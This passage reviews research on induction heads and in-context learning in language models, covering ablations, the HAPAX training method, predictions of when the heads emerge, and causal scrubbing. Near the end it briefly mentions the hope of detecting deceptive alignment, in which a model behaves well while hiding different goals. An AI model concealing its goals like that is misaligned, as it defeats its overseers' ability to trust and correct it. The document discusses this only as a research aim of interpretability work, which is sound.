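Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Seven were Pythia models (a family of open models released with their training checkpoints), four were versions of GPT-2, and one was Llama 2. To represent each kind, they took the top 2% of heads on its score. The two sets shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five.

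Induction scores and function vector scores are correlated, so the two kinds of head are not cleanly separated. In most models, a typical function vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranked about as high on function vector score. Removing heads in order of their induction score therefore soon removes heads that also carry task information.

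The researchers dealt with this with what they call ablation with exclusion. To remove *n* induction heads, they took the *n* heads with the highest induction scores, skipping any in the top 2% for function vectors. They chose function vector heads the same way, skipping any in the top 2% for induction. They removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, replacing each head's output with its average. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt, and used other tasks to identify the function vector heads.

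Before the exclusion, their results were similar to Crosbie and Shutova's. Removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, though removing function vector heads hurt it even more. With the exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still hurt it badly, and the gap between the effects of removing function vector heads and induction heads grew with model size. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters.

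On the 2022 in-context learning score, by contrast, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference was smaller in larger models.

The design probably favors function vector heads slightly. Their score measures an effect on few-shot answers, which is close to the outcome being tested, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens. Choosing the heads on one set of tasks and testing them on another reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The exclusion also removes heads that do both jobs from the induction group. If those heads use matching to identify the task, then induction contributes to few-shot learning in a way the design can't detect.

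Yin and Steinhardt consider the possibility that function vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. They reply that removing function vector heads with low induction scores still hurts in-context learning a lot. This is a fair reply for those heads, but it doesn't explain the function vector heads that also have high induction scores.

The researchers prefer a different account, in which induction heads are an early form of function vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became strong function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined. The researchers saw no head change in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the function vector mechanism, and suggest testing this by removing induction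 heads during training.

### How both results can be right

The two ablation studies used different tasks. In Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks, the answer is always a label that appears in the prompt and has no meaning outside it, so a head that finds a similar example and copies its label is well suited to them. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require a word that the prompt does not contain, such as a translation or a capital city.

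The studies also differed in what they measured. Crosbie and Shutova tested whether a model needs the heads that score highest on prefix matching, and found that it does. Yin and Steinhardt tested how much such heads contribute when the strongest function vector heads are left intact, and found that they contribute very little in larger models. A head that serves as both an induction head and a function vector head counts as evidence for induction in the first study and for neither mechanism in the second. Crosbie and Shutova's title calls induction heads "essential", a stronger claim than their design supports for ordinary language tasks. The knockout result does support the claim for letter patterns, because the knockout disrupts the head's matching and leaves the rest of the head intact.

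Yin and Steinhardt did not test Llama-3-8B or the letter patterns. Applying their exclusion to both would show how much of the 31.6-point drop came from heads that also encode the task.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of up to 3 billion parameters, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary model, one started shallow and grew by duplicating its own layers, and one ran the same block of layers twice. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy and raised loss on late tokens more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. The grown model had duplicated its early induction heads along with its layers. How much a model relies on these heads therefore depends on how its developers built it as well as on its size.

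Attention heads may not account for the whole effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in eight small open models, removing the strongest induction head hurt performance on a synthetic copying task, but removing the MLP block in the same layer hurt it as much or more. In Pythia 70M, the score fell by 2.16 without the MLP block and by 1.41 without the head. Models with stronger induction heads tended to gain more from context, but with only eight models the correlation (0.57) was not statistically significant.

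### Training a model not to copy

These ablations all used fully trained models, so they don't show how the few-shot ability developed. A model might need induction heads early in training and later stop relying on them, or it might never have needed them for few-shot learning. Testing this required interfering with the heads during training.

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) first tried two more direct ways to suppress induction heads, and both failed. When they penalised the heads' attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position. When they reset the weights of any head that began to act as an induction head, a small model ended up with three times as many of them. They concluded that changing the model's incentives would work better.

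Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves the text alone but ignores the model's loss wherever copying would have given the right answer. A position *j* is masked if its token and the one before it have already occurred side by side:

M = { j : (xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) for some i with 1 < i < j }

The loss is then the usual average over the set U of positions that are not in M:

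L = −(1/|U|) Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens), summed over t in U

Suppose that the next token in the earlier example, *Mrs Olwen Thrup smiled . Then Mrs Olwen*, is *Thrup*. The second *Mrs* counts towards the loss because *Then Mrs* is a new pair. The second *Olwen* and the second *Thrup* don't count, because *Mrs Olwen* and *Olwen Thrup* have both occurred before. If the next token were *frowned* instead, it would count, and a model that had given *Thrup* a high probability would have a higher loss. HAPAX therefore gives the model a reason to avoid copying, since it penalises the model when copying is wrong but doesn't reward it when copying is right.

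Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and one with HAPAX, which masked 13.2 billion (31.7%) of the tokens. They gave each model 25 random tokens and the start of a repeat, and checked whether it could complete the repeat. The HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

Masking nearly a third of the data might have weakened the model generally, so the researchers trained a third model for 5,000 steps with the same number of positions masked at random. At step 5,000, it completed random repeats 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. HAPAX therefore copied less because of which positions were masked.

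The HAPAX model still had some induction heads, so the experiment tests what happens when they are far fewer and weaker, not when they are absent. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads scored above 80% on prefix matching at some point, after a sudden rise. In the HAPAX model only one did, and its score rose gradually, over about 1,800 steps. Of the ten heads that matched prefixes best in the HAPAX model, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to.

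### What the model could still do

The researchers tested both models on 34 tasks whose answers can't in general be copied from the prompt, with five examples each. Because some tasks have only a few possible answers, the right one often appeared among the examples by chance, and a model could answer correctly by repeating it. They therefore ran a second version that left out every example with the same answer as the query. The table gives accuracy in percent.

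| Tasks | Standard, ordinary model | Standard, HAPAX | Answer excluded, ordinary model | Answer excluded, HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-level rules (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translating a word (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying a passage (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
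| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

On the standard test, HAPAX scored 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the answer was kept out of the examples, HAPAX scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, and HAPAX did better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the difference was statistically significant. HAPAX usually did worse on tasks where the answer was in the prompt, as one would expect. For instance, when asked for the first of three listed items, it was right 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

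The seven-point lead is not good evidence that HAPAX makes a model better at few-shot learning. When a task has only a few labels and the examples leave out the right one, every label shown is wrong for the query, so a model that has learned not to repeat itself has an advantage that has little to do with understanding the task. This advantage can be large. In a second pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model scored 28.8% on the standard test of judging a passage's sentiment and 86.7% when the right answer was missing from the examples.

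The rows on word forms and translation are easier to interpret because excluding the answer hardly changed them. HAPAX did better on both, although neither model translated well.

Few-shot ability also appeared at a similar time in the ordinary and HAPAX models. In two further pairs of models trained as a check, accuracy with the answer excluded stayed below 3% until about step 3,000, then rose in both kinds of model together. The ordinary models' in-context learning score had peaked by step 1,600. At the main run's average of about 2.1 million tokens per step, that peak falls at about 3.4 billion tokens, inside the window Olsson and colleagues reported, and the rise in few-shot ability begins at about 6.3 billion. So in these runs, even the ordinary models did not gain this kind of few-shot ability during the phase change.

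Yin and Steinhardt reported that few-shot accuracy began to improve around the time induction heads appeared. Their test included tasks that a model can partly solve by copying from the prompt, which may explain the difference. They looked at only eight checkpoints.

The larger pair of models gave similar results to the first, with HAPAX at 25.2% against 23.0% on the standard test and 30.3% against 18.4% with the answer excluded. The main caveat is that the headline numbers come from one training run per condition. The two extra pairs showed the same patterns, but the researchers trained them on different hardware and in a different number format, so they are not exact replications.

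A harsher version of HAPAX complicates the result. It also masked tokens that were similar to ones that could be copied, such as the same word with and without a leading space, which raised the masked share to 52.5%. Random repetition then fell by 89%, but accuracy on the 34 tasks also fell, to 10.9% on the standard test and 12.8% with the answer excluded. Şahin and colleagues attribute this to the loss of useful training signal, which is plausible because more than half of the tokens were masked. Someone who believes that few-shot learning needs induction heads could also cite this result, since this model copied the least.

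Removing just two previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's few-shot accuracy to nearly zero, while the HAPAX models lost accuracy more gradually as previous-token heads were removed. Function vector heads also formed in the HAPAX model, and removing them hurt it more than removing the best prefix-matching heads did. Other circuits also use previous-token heads, so the ordinary model's loss of accuracy can't be attributed to induction alone. But the results suggest that an ordinary model relies on the induction circuit once it has formed, and that a model trained under other incentives can learn few-shot tasks another way.

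### What the jump in the score records

The HAPAX experiment also suggests that the in-context learning score, the main measure in the 2022 study, can miss a model's ability to learn from context. In the check runs, the ordinary models' score rose to about 0.45 nats and settled at 0.42, close to the 0.4 that Olsson and colleagues had found. The HAPAX models' score stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then went negative, meaning that they predicted late tokens worse than early ones. They still did about as well as the ordinary models on the 34 tasks.

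Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the score using only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be copied from earlier in the text. The sudden jump in the ordinary model disappeared, and the difference between the two models was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the jump mostly reflects the model learning to copy. Ordinary text is so repetitive that learning to copy changes the average loss substantially, and the score reflects this even if nothing else has changed.

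This would also help explain why a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model had nearly the same score in 2022. Both can copy, so if copying makes up most of the score, their scores should be close.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) presents a method for tracing parts of a model to their origins in the training data, and reports direct causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning. Suppressing the heads' formation during training lowered the in-context learning score, and encouraging it raised the score. But this score is a close variant of the one used in 2022: the loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the first 50. The experiment therefore supports the link between induction heads and copying, but does not test few-shot learning.

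Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, measured few-shot learning while trying to encourage induction heads to form. They mixed the training text with snippets in which a sequence of 20 random tokens appeared twice in a row. They started with a high rate of snippets and reduced it to zero by the end of training. This made induction heads appear in earlier layers in models with 130 million and 500 million parameters. At one billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had stronger early induction heads than the one trained with the snippets.

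Few-shot scores on standard benchmarks barely changed at any model size. At a billion parameters, the best model with snippets scored 24.3 and the model without them scored 24.2. On a set of simpler tasks from Todd and colleagues, the billion-parameter model without snippets did clearly better. Removing the strongest induction heads in each layer of that model cut its score there by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. However, Sabry and Belz did not separate out heads that also carried a representation of the task. Their main point is that a head can be easy to detect even if the model does not depend on it.

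### How much of the majority claim survives

The claim that induction heads are behind most in-context learning holds up best under the 2022 definition of in-context learning. Training a model against copying flattened the in-context learning score, and removing induction heads lowered it more than removing function vector heads did in most of the models Yin and Steinhardt studied. But they also found that this difference shrinks as models get larger, so it is risky to extend the claim to much larger models.

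Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models is probably wrong for few-shot learning. The case against it is strongest for tasks whose answer is not in the prompt. In Crosbie and Shutova's knockout experiment, induction heads played a large part in tasks that amount to finding a similar example and copying its label. This is a form of in-context learning, but a narrower one than most people have in mind when they cite the 2022 study.

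The phase change has appeared in every replication covered here, including the ordinary models in the HAPAX study, which went through it at the expected point in training. Later work has revised the account of which ability arrives with it. Copying appears abruptly, but few-shot accuracy in Yin and Steinhardt's Pythia models kept rising gradually through the rest of training, long after the induction heads had formed.

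It is still unsettled whether induction heads are a step in forming function vector heads. Many induction heads in ordinary models do become function vector heads, but HAPAX produced function vector heads with almost no strong induction heads beforehand, so a model doesn't seem to need that step.

None of these studies tested a model near the size of today's leading systems. Yin and Steinhardt's control for function vector heads stops at 7 billion parameters, the HAPAX training runs stop at 2.8 billion, and Crosbie and Shutova's largest model has 20 billion. HAPAX also used contexts of only 2,048 tokens, while a current model may have a whole book to search, and induction heads are good at finding earlier text. If the trend with size in Yin and Steinhardt's results continued, induction heads would contribute even less to few-shot learning in a frontier model. The grown and looped models that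 Kapl and colleagues trained are a reason not to rely on that trend, because they were no larger than the ordinary model they were compared with but depended more on induction heads.

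## Why induction heads form suddenly, and whether the moment can be predicted

The 2022 study left open why induction heads form so abruptly, and why at that point in training. Later researchers have mostly studied this in small models trained on artificial tasks, where they can repeat a run many times, changing one thing each time. They have a fairly good explanation for the abruptness, which is that the circuit has several parts that are of little use without one another. They also have an equation that predicts roughly when the heads will form in a new training run.

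### Holding part of the circuit fixed

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* reproduces the phase change in a small model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. A training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. Each training sequence shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the characters. The model has to give that character's label. The labels are reassigned at random for every sequence, so memorising them doesn't help.

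The loss first fell to about 0.69, the value for giving two labels a 50% chance each, and stayed there. The model had learned that the answer was one of the two labels shown but not which one. Then the loss dropped suddenly to almost zero, accuracy rose to 99.99%, and induction heads formed in the second layer.

To find out what made the drop sudden, the researchers studied a network with a single second-layer head, which still showed it. In a method they call clamping, they replaced one computation inside the network with its correct result throughout training and let the rest learn as usual. If the rest learned smoothly, the suddenness must have depended on the computation they had replaced.

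| What the researchers supplied | What the network still had to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| A first-layer head that always attends to the previous token | Copying that token forward, matching, copying the label | Much the same |
| Everything the previous-token head does | Matching, copying the label | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
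| Correct copying of the label | The previous-token head, matching | A small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Correct attention to the right label | Copying the label | A smooth fall |
| The previous-token head and correct copying | Matching | Close to a smooth fall |

The researchers concluded that the drop in loss comes from the interaction of three subcircuits. The first is the previous-token head, the second matches the current token to the information that head writes, and the third copies the label to the output. Earlier work had concentrated on the first two, and many people had assumed that copying was easy. In their runs, networks that had to learn only one of the three did so more or less smoothly, while those that had to learn two or more went through a plateau and then a drop.

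Clamping was imperfect, since supplying the previous-token head's output also kept it separate from the other information in the residual stream, which made the remaining task a little easier. The researchers still preferred it to copying trained weights from another network, because the results of copying depended heavily on each network's random initial weights.

The researchers also examined why so many heads do the same job. All eight second-layer heads showed some induction behaviour, and their contributions added up. The strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, and so did the other seven together without it. Networks trained with only one second-layer head all learned the task, but later than the full network did. Extra heads speed up learning, but they don't explain the suddenness, since each head alone still produced a sudden drop in loss.

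### How smooth parts make a steep curve

An invented example shows why parts that depend on one another produce a plateau and a drop. Suppose that a network has only three adjustable numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, that its output is their product, and that the right output is 1. The loss is ½(1 − abc)². Training changes each number in proportion to how much the change would lower the loss:

rate of change of a = (1 − abc) × bc

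The rules for *b* and *c* have the same form. If all three numbers start at 0.1, *bc* is 0.01, so each number grows at a rate of only about 0.01.

| Time | Each number | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.00 |

For the first six units of time the loss barely moves, although all three numbers are growing. Each one's growth speeds up the others, and most of the fall in loss happens between times 8 and 10. If *b* and *c* are fixed at 1 from the start, as clamping does to parts of the real circuit, the rate of change of *a* is just 1 − *a*. The loss then falls from 0.41 to 0.05 in the first unit of time, with no plateau.

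The researchers used a version of this toy model with three lists of numbers instead of three single numbers, and proved that the plateau comes from a saddle point, where the slope of the loss is zero even though lower values lie nearby. Training moves away from such a point slowly.

The same reasoning exposes a problem with progress measures, which researchers compute from a network's internals at successive checkpoints to watch a circuit form. At each checkpoint of an ordinary run, the researchers gave the induction head perfect attention and measured the loss to estimate how well the network could copy at that point. This measure also changed suddenly, although copying developed smoothly when the network had perfect attention throughout training. In an ordinary run, copying can't improve quickly until the other parts work, so a sudden jump in a progress measure doesn't show that the part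 it tracks would develop suddenly if the other parts already worked. However, progress measures need only saved checkpoints, while clamping requires retraining the network.

Clamping also showed why some data delay the drop. Having more kinds of character slowed only the learning of matching, and having more possible labels slowed only the learning of copying. The researchers suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. They also found that each subcircuit learned much faster alone than the full circuit did, so short runs on individual subcircuits might indicate how a change in the data would affect a long run. They did not test either idea on a language model.

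### Nineteen quantities, three of which matter

The toy model has three numbers by design. A two-layer transformer has many thousands of weights, and it isn't obvious that so few numbers could describe its training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved that under certain conditions 19 numbers are enough, whatever the size of the model.

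The task is to read a list of items, each followed by its label, and then give the label for one of the items. The model is a simplified two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLP blocks, and each layer's output is kept separate from its input instead of being added to it. When each item is a list of 64 numbers, the model has 114,688 weights. The proof assumes that all the weights start at zero, that every training step averages over all possible data, and that rotating the items or the labels leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

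A rotation doesn't change the data overall, so it can't change the average training step either. This restricts each block of a weight matrix to zero, a simple fixed pattern multiplied by one number, or a sum of two such patterns. The whole model has 19 of these multipliers. Weights of this form produce training steps of the same form, so a model whose weights start at zero keeps this form throughout training.

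When Muşat and colleagues trained the model, only three of the 19 quantities grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the final item attend to the label of the matching item, and one sends that label to the output. The clamping experiments had separated the same three functions. When the researchers let only these three quantities change, the loss followed almost the same curve, shifted slightly earlier.

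They then proved how long each takes to pass one half, in a list of N item-label pairs:

- The output quantity emerges first, after a time proportional to N.
- Matching emerges next, after a time proportional to N².
- Attention to the previous item emerges last, also after a time proportional to N².

The output learns first, then matching, then the first layer, because of what each can learn before the others work. An untrained attention layer spreads its attention evenly, so it returns an average of everything in the list. The right label's share of that average is proportional to 1/N, which is enough for the output to start learning. The first layer also returns a weak trace of the right item, again proportional to 1/N, but matching has to learn from this trace through an attention layer that is itself diluted by N. Once the output and matching work, the first layer gets a strong gradient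 toward attending correctly, and it soon does.

For long lists, doubling the number of pairs should multiply the time to an induction head by about four. Muşat and colleagues confirmed this trend in simulations. The timing proof also assumes, among other things, that only the three quantities can change and that the question always concerns the last pair in the list. The proof explains how the circuit could form in this order, but it doesn't predict when the circuit will form in a real language model.

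### An equation for real text

For models trained on ordinary text, the best prediction available comes from measurement. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* draws on 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained 29 of them, and the other six were Pythia models. They varied the batch size B (texts per weight update) and the context size C (tokens per text). For each model, they tracked the best prefix-matching score of any head, fitted three straight lines to the curve, and took the point where the first line met the second as the moment of emergence. The number of updates U before that moment was close to

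U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), where T = e^13.26, about 574,000

Multiplying by B × C, the number of tokens per update, gives the number of tokens:

N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Doubling the batch size therefore reduces the number of updates by about 23% but raises the number of tokens by about 55%. For the Pythia models, which used batches of 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens, the equation predicts that the score starts to rise after about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Yin and Steinhardt put the appearance of the heads in these models at around step 1,000, but they had few checkpoints.

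The researchers report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This somewhat overstates the equation's accuracy, because B and C are part of both quantities. Larger batches, for example, raise both the predicted and observed token counts for a given number of updates. Their test on models left out of the fit is a better guide. In that test, the equation accounted for between 77% and 93% of the variation in the number of updates, which is still a good result for two variables. When the researchers repeated six of the settings with two more random starting points each, the moment of emergence changed little.

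Model size made no detectable difference (p = 0.97), which agrees with the 2022 observation that models of very different sizes form induction heads at a similar point. However, the largest model tested had 6.9 billion parameters, and all the models above 350 million were Pythia models with the same batch and context sizes. The equation also has no term for the learning rate, which was the same in all 29 models the researchers trained themselves. A developer who used a very different rate would probably have to estimate T again.

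The equation seems to contradict Muşat and colleagues' finding that longer lists delay the heads, because in the language models the heads formed after fewer updates when the context was longer. The researchers behind the equation discuss a similar conflict with other work and suggest that context length has several effects. A longer text gives the model more tokens to learn from at each update and contains more repeated word pairs, but it also makes the right earlier token harder to find. In Muşat and colleagues' task, the model learns only from its answer at the end of the list, so a longer list adds distractors but no practice. Ordinary text gives the model practice at every token, and in most of these models that benefit seems to have outweighed the difficulty.

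### How much repetition the heads need

The equation predicts when induction heads form, if they form at all. They did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. The researchers suspected that such short texts contain too few repeated pairs, and tested this by controlling two properties of the training text.

Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the text. Reliability is the share of those recurring tokens whose next token also followed an earlier occurrence. In the ten-token text *Mrs Olwen Thrup smiled . Then Mrs Olwen frowned again*, two tokens recur (*Mrs* and *Olwen*), so the frequency is 0.2. *Mrs* is followed by *Olwen* again, but *Olwen* is followed by a new token, so the reliability is 0.5.

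The researchers trained 60 small models on artificial text built from the word-pair statistics of real web pages, each with a different combination of the two properties. Whether strong induction heads formed depended on a boundary that they summarised as

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

On this line, their fitted formula gives a best prefix-matching score of 0.5. Reaching that score takes a reliability of about 0.37 if one token in ten is a repeat, and about 0.20 if half the tokens are repeats. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency, and a reliability of 0.1 was too low at every frequency they tried.

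In a separate experiment on natural text, the researchers varied the share of passages that contained any repeated pair. More repetition made the heads strengthen faster once they had started to form, but had no significant effect on when they started. Batch size and context size therefore seem to determine when the heads start to form, and repetition in the text seems to determine how strong they become. This study uses the 2022 finding more directly than any other in this section, since there would be no moment to predict if the heads did not form abruptly.

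### When there is more than one change

Copying a label from the prompt is an unusually simple form of in-context learning. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) gave a small two-layer model a harder problem in *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*. Each of three tasks assigned its own labels to the same 64 items. The model saw four items with their labels under one task, then had to label a fifth item that was not among the examples. It had to work out the task from the examples and recall the fifth item's label for that task, much as a language model does when the examples in a prompt are countries and their capitals.

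The model's accuracy rose in three jumps, and the researchers found a different circuit after each one:

| Accuracy | Where the first layer attends | Where the second layer attends |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | The item to be labelled | The item to be labelled |
| About 75% | The labels in the examples | The item to be labelled |
| 100% | From each label to its item | The labels, which now also carry their items |

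In the first stage, the model ignored the examples and guessed among the answers it had memorised for the three tasks. In the second, it used the example labels to rule some of those answers out, without checking which item each label belonged to. In a simplified version with two tasks and no repeated labels, if one of the two candidate labels appears in the examples, the other must be right. Minegishi and colleagues calculated that this method would be about 79% accurate with eight items and 56% with 32, and their models closely matched those figures. The final circuit starts the way an induction circuit does, by linking each label to the item before it.

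The stages depended on the number of tasks and items. With only one task, the model improved in a single jump, as it does on the copying task. With many more items, it skipped the middle stage, because the trick with the labels then gains almost nothing. With fewer items, it skipped the first stage. A forecast based on one version of the task would therefore have given the wrong number of changes for another.

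With two heads per layer instead of one, accuracy rose smoothly rather than in jumps. One head kept relying on memory while the other learned to use the examples. The researchers' measures of the individual circuits still changed abruptly. This supports, on a very small scale, Nanda's suggestion that many circuits form suddenly without a visible change in the loss. A smooth learning curve is therefore poor evidence that nothing sudden is happening inside a model.

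### An ability that fades

In-context learning can also disappear. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained 12-layer models to label handwritten characters, with eight labelled examples before each question. A model could copy the answer from the examples, because three of the eight always came from the right class, or memorise it, because each class kept the same label throughout training. To see which method a model was using, the researchers tested it on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, where only the examples could help.

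Singh and colleagues trained models that learned to use the examples in their context, then slowly stopped doing so while the training loss kept falling. Earlier work with the same settings had ended after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, so it did not show the decline. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Making the model deeper did not prevent the decline. More classes slowed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to stop it. They point out that this is in a sense the reverse of grokking, because the model moves from a general method to a less general one.

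*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which in-context learning and the strategy that replaces it compete but also help each other develop. In-context learning declines because of a long-run bias towards the other strategy. When the researchers made the examples in the context match the question exactly, the bias disappeared and in-context learning lasted.

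These experiments tested an ability on an artificial task, so they don't show that language models lose their induction heads. The 2022 study found that the in-context learning score stayed level after the phase change. One likely reason is that ordinary text keeps introducing names and phrases the model has never seen, so the model can't replace copying with memorising as it can when the set of characters is fixed. The results still matter for anyone who tests a model at one checkpoint and assumes the result will hold later, because in these runs the loss kept falling while the ability was being lost.

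### Known changes and unknown ones

Researchers can predict only a change they already knew about here. The batch-and-context equation can help a developer decide when to save checkpoints to observe induction heads forming, but nobody could have used it to discover that induction heads existed. The researchers fitted it to 35 runs in which the heads had formed, using a score designed by people who had already analyzed the circuit. Safety work would need a warning about an ability that nobody has seen yet, for which there are no earlier runs and no score.

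The other methods have the same limitation. Clamping needs even more knowledge than the equation does, because researchers must know the correct result of a computation before they can supply it. Minegishi and colleagues measured three circuits but defined those measures from the attention patterns they saw in each stage.

The 19-quantity analysis comes closest to predicting something unknown. Before any training takes place, it uses the task and the architecture to derive a short list of everything training could build. An induction head is on that list, and the researchers needed only to see which quantities grew. But they chose a task that an induction head solves, and the proof depends on data with a symmetry that natural language doesn't have. Another approach uses the local learning coefficient, a measure of a network's complexity, as a general sign of internal change, so that researchers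 don't have to name the circuit first.

The study behind the equation does not establish whether the same rule applies to other sudden changes. It might, because earlier work found that batch size also affects when models develop attention patterns that follow grammar. Even if it does, the constant T would probably differ between abilities, and the only known way to estimate it is to train models that acquire the ability and record when they do.

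## Circuit research on language models after the discovery

Some researchers studied the finished induction circuit rather than how it forms. Their work is relevant to safety for a different reason. Anyone who hopes to check a model by looking inside it needs to know how good an explanation of its workings has to be. Because the induction head was one of the few parts of a language model that people could explain at all, researchers used it to test their standards and tools.

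### Replications printed with the 2022 study

Olsson and colleagues invited outside researchers already investigating induction heads to comment on their study, and printed two replications at the end of it. Adam Scherlis, writing for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported that his group had found that two-layer attention-only models reliably develop the induction circuit, often with exactly one previous-token head and one induction head.

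The Redwood researchers then replaced each head's attention scores with a simple rule. Removing a head raises the model's loss, and they measured how much of that increase the rule avoided. For the previous-token head, the rule "always attend to the token before" avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, the rule "attend to whatever followed an exact earlier match, and otherwise to the first token" avoided about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%, leaving about a quarter of the attention's contribution unexplained.

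Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the 2022 behavioural test to publicly available models. He found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onward. When he gave the models a paragraph twice, the clearest of these heads attended from almost every token in the repeat to the token that had followed it the first time. He also found that models easily learned induction from artificial texts only four tokens long, and suspected that the minimum length depends on the data. This fits the later finding that induction heads did not form on very short natural texts.

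The replications by Scherlis and Lieberum both concern the circuit. Neither researcher reported when the heads form or whether in-context learning jumps at the same time.

### A stricter test of the standard account

Later that year, Redwood researchers tested the circuit more rigorously. An explanation of a circuit implies that everything it leaves out is irrelevant. In *Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) test this by replacing every component input that shouldn't matter under the explanation with the value it takes on a different, randomly chosen text. They make all the replacements at once. If the explanation is right, the model should predict as well as before.

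Chan and colleagues prefer to replace an output with one from another real text rather than set it to zero, because the replacement stays within the usual range and loses only its connection to the current text.

The standard account of an induction head makes three testable claims: the query comes only from the current token, the key only from the previous-token head, and the value only from the token that the head copies.

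A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, describes how the researchers tested these claims on a two-layer attention-only model, using web text cut off at tokens after which induction often helps prediction. The model's loss was 0.160 with the induction heads intact and 0.213 when their outputs came from unrelated texts. Each figure in the table is the percentage of this 0.053 gap recovered under a given explanation.

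| Explanation | Query only | Key only | Value only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Also allow for how the first-layer heads attend on average to the current and previous tokens | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Also let the head match on the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Also let four first-layer heads run unaltered | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Instead, treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

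The standard account recovered only 35% of the gap, and its claim about the query was the weakest. Induction heads in this model used information from several first-layer heads and compared more than one token. The explanation in the fourth row recovered 91%, but it lets four heads run unaltered and so explains little about what they do. Chan and colleagues prefer the explanation in the last row, which recovers slightly less but makes a definite claim about three of those heads.

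The 35% is lower than Redwood's earlier 65% because the test was stricter. The earlier test idealised where a head attended and left the rest of the model alone, while this one also cut off every source of information that the standard account doesn't mention. The result can't have surprised Anthropic much, because when the Redwood researchers described the experiment to some of the people behind the 2022 study and asked them to guess the result, the guesses were roughly right. The heads exist and copy as described, but the two-step account of how they do it is a simplification even in a two-layer model, where researchers understand them best.

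This uses the circuit directly, because the numbers measure how accurately the published account describes it. None of the numbers depends on the phase change.

### What Redwood concluded

Chan and colleagues had safety uses in mind. They imagined that large interpretability projects, run shortly before the release of a very powerful model, would need a standard way to check many people's explanations. They also hoped to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while concealing different goals. When a weak, trusted model and a strong, untrusted one behave alike, researchers might compare the explanations of their behavior without having to understand either explanation.

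Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, later reviewed the work in a comment under the post. He wrote that its main contribution was negative results, and that he was glad these led the group to abandon interpretability research a few months later. In his view, the experiments showed that "induction heads are not the simple circuit which many people claimed". He thought few others had built on the method, partly because it makes explanations look bad. A reply lists several uses of it on very small models. In one of these, an explanation of how a model does modular arithmetic held up well.

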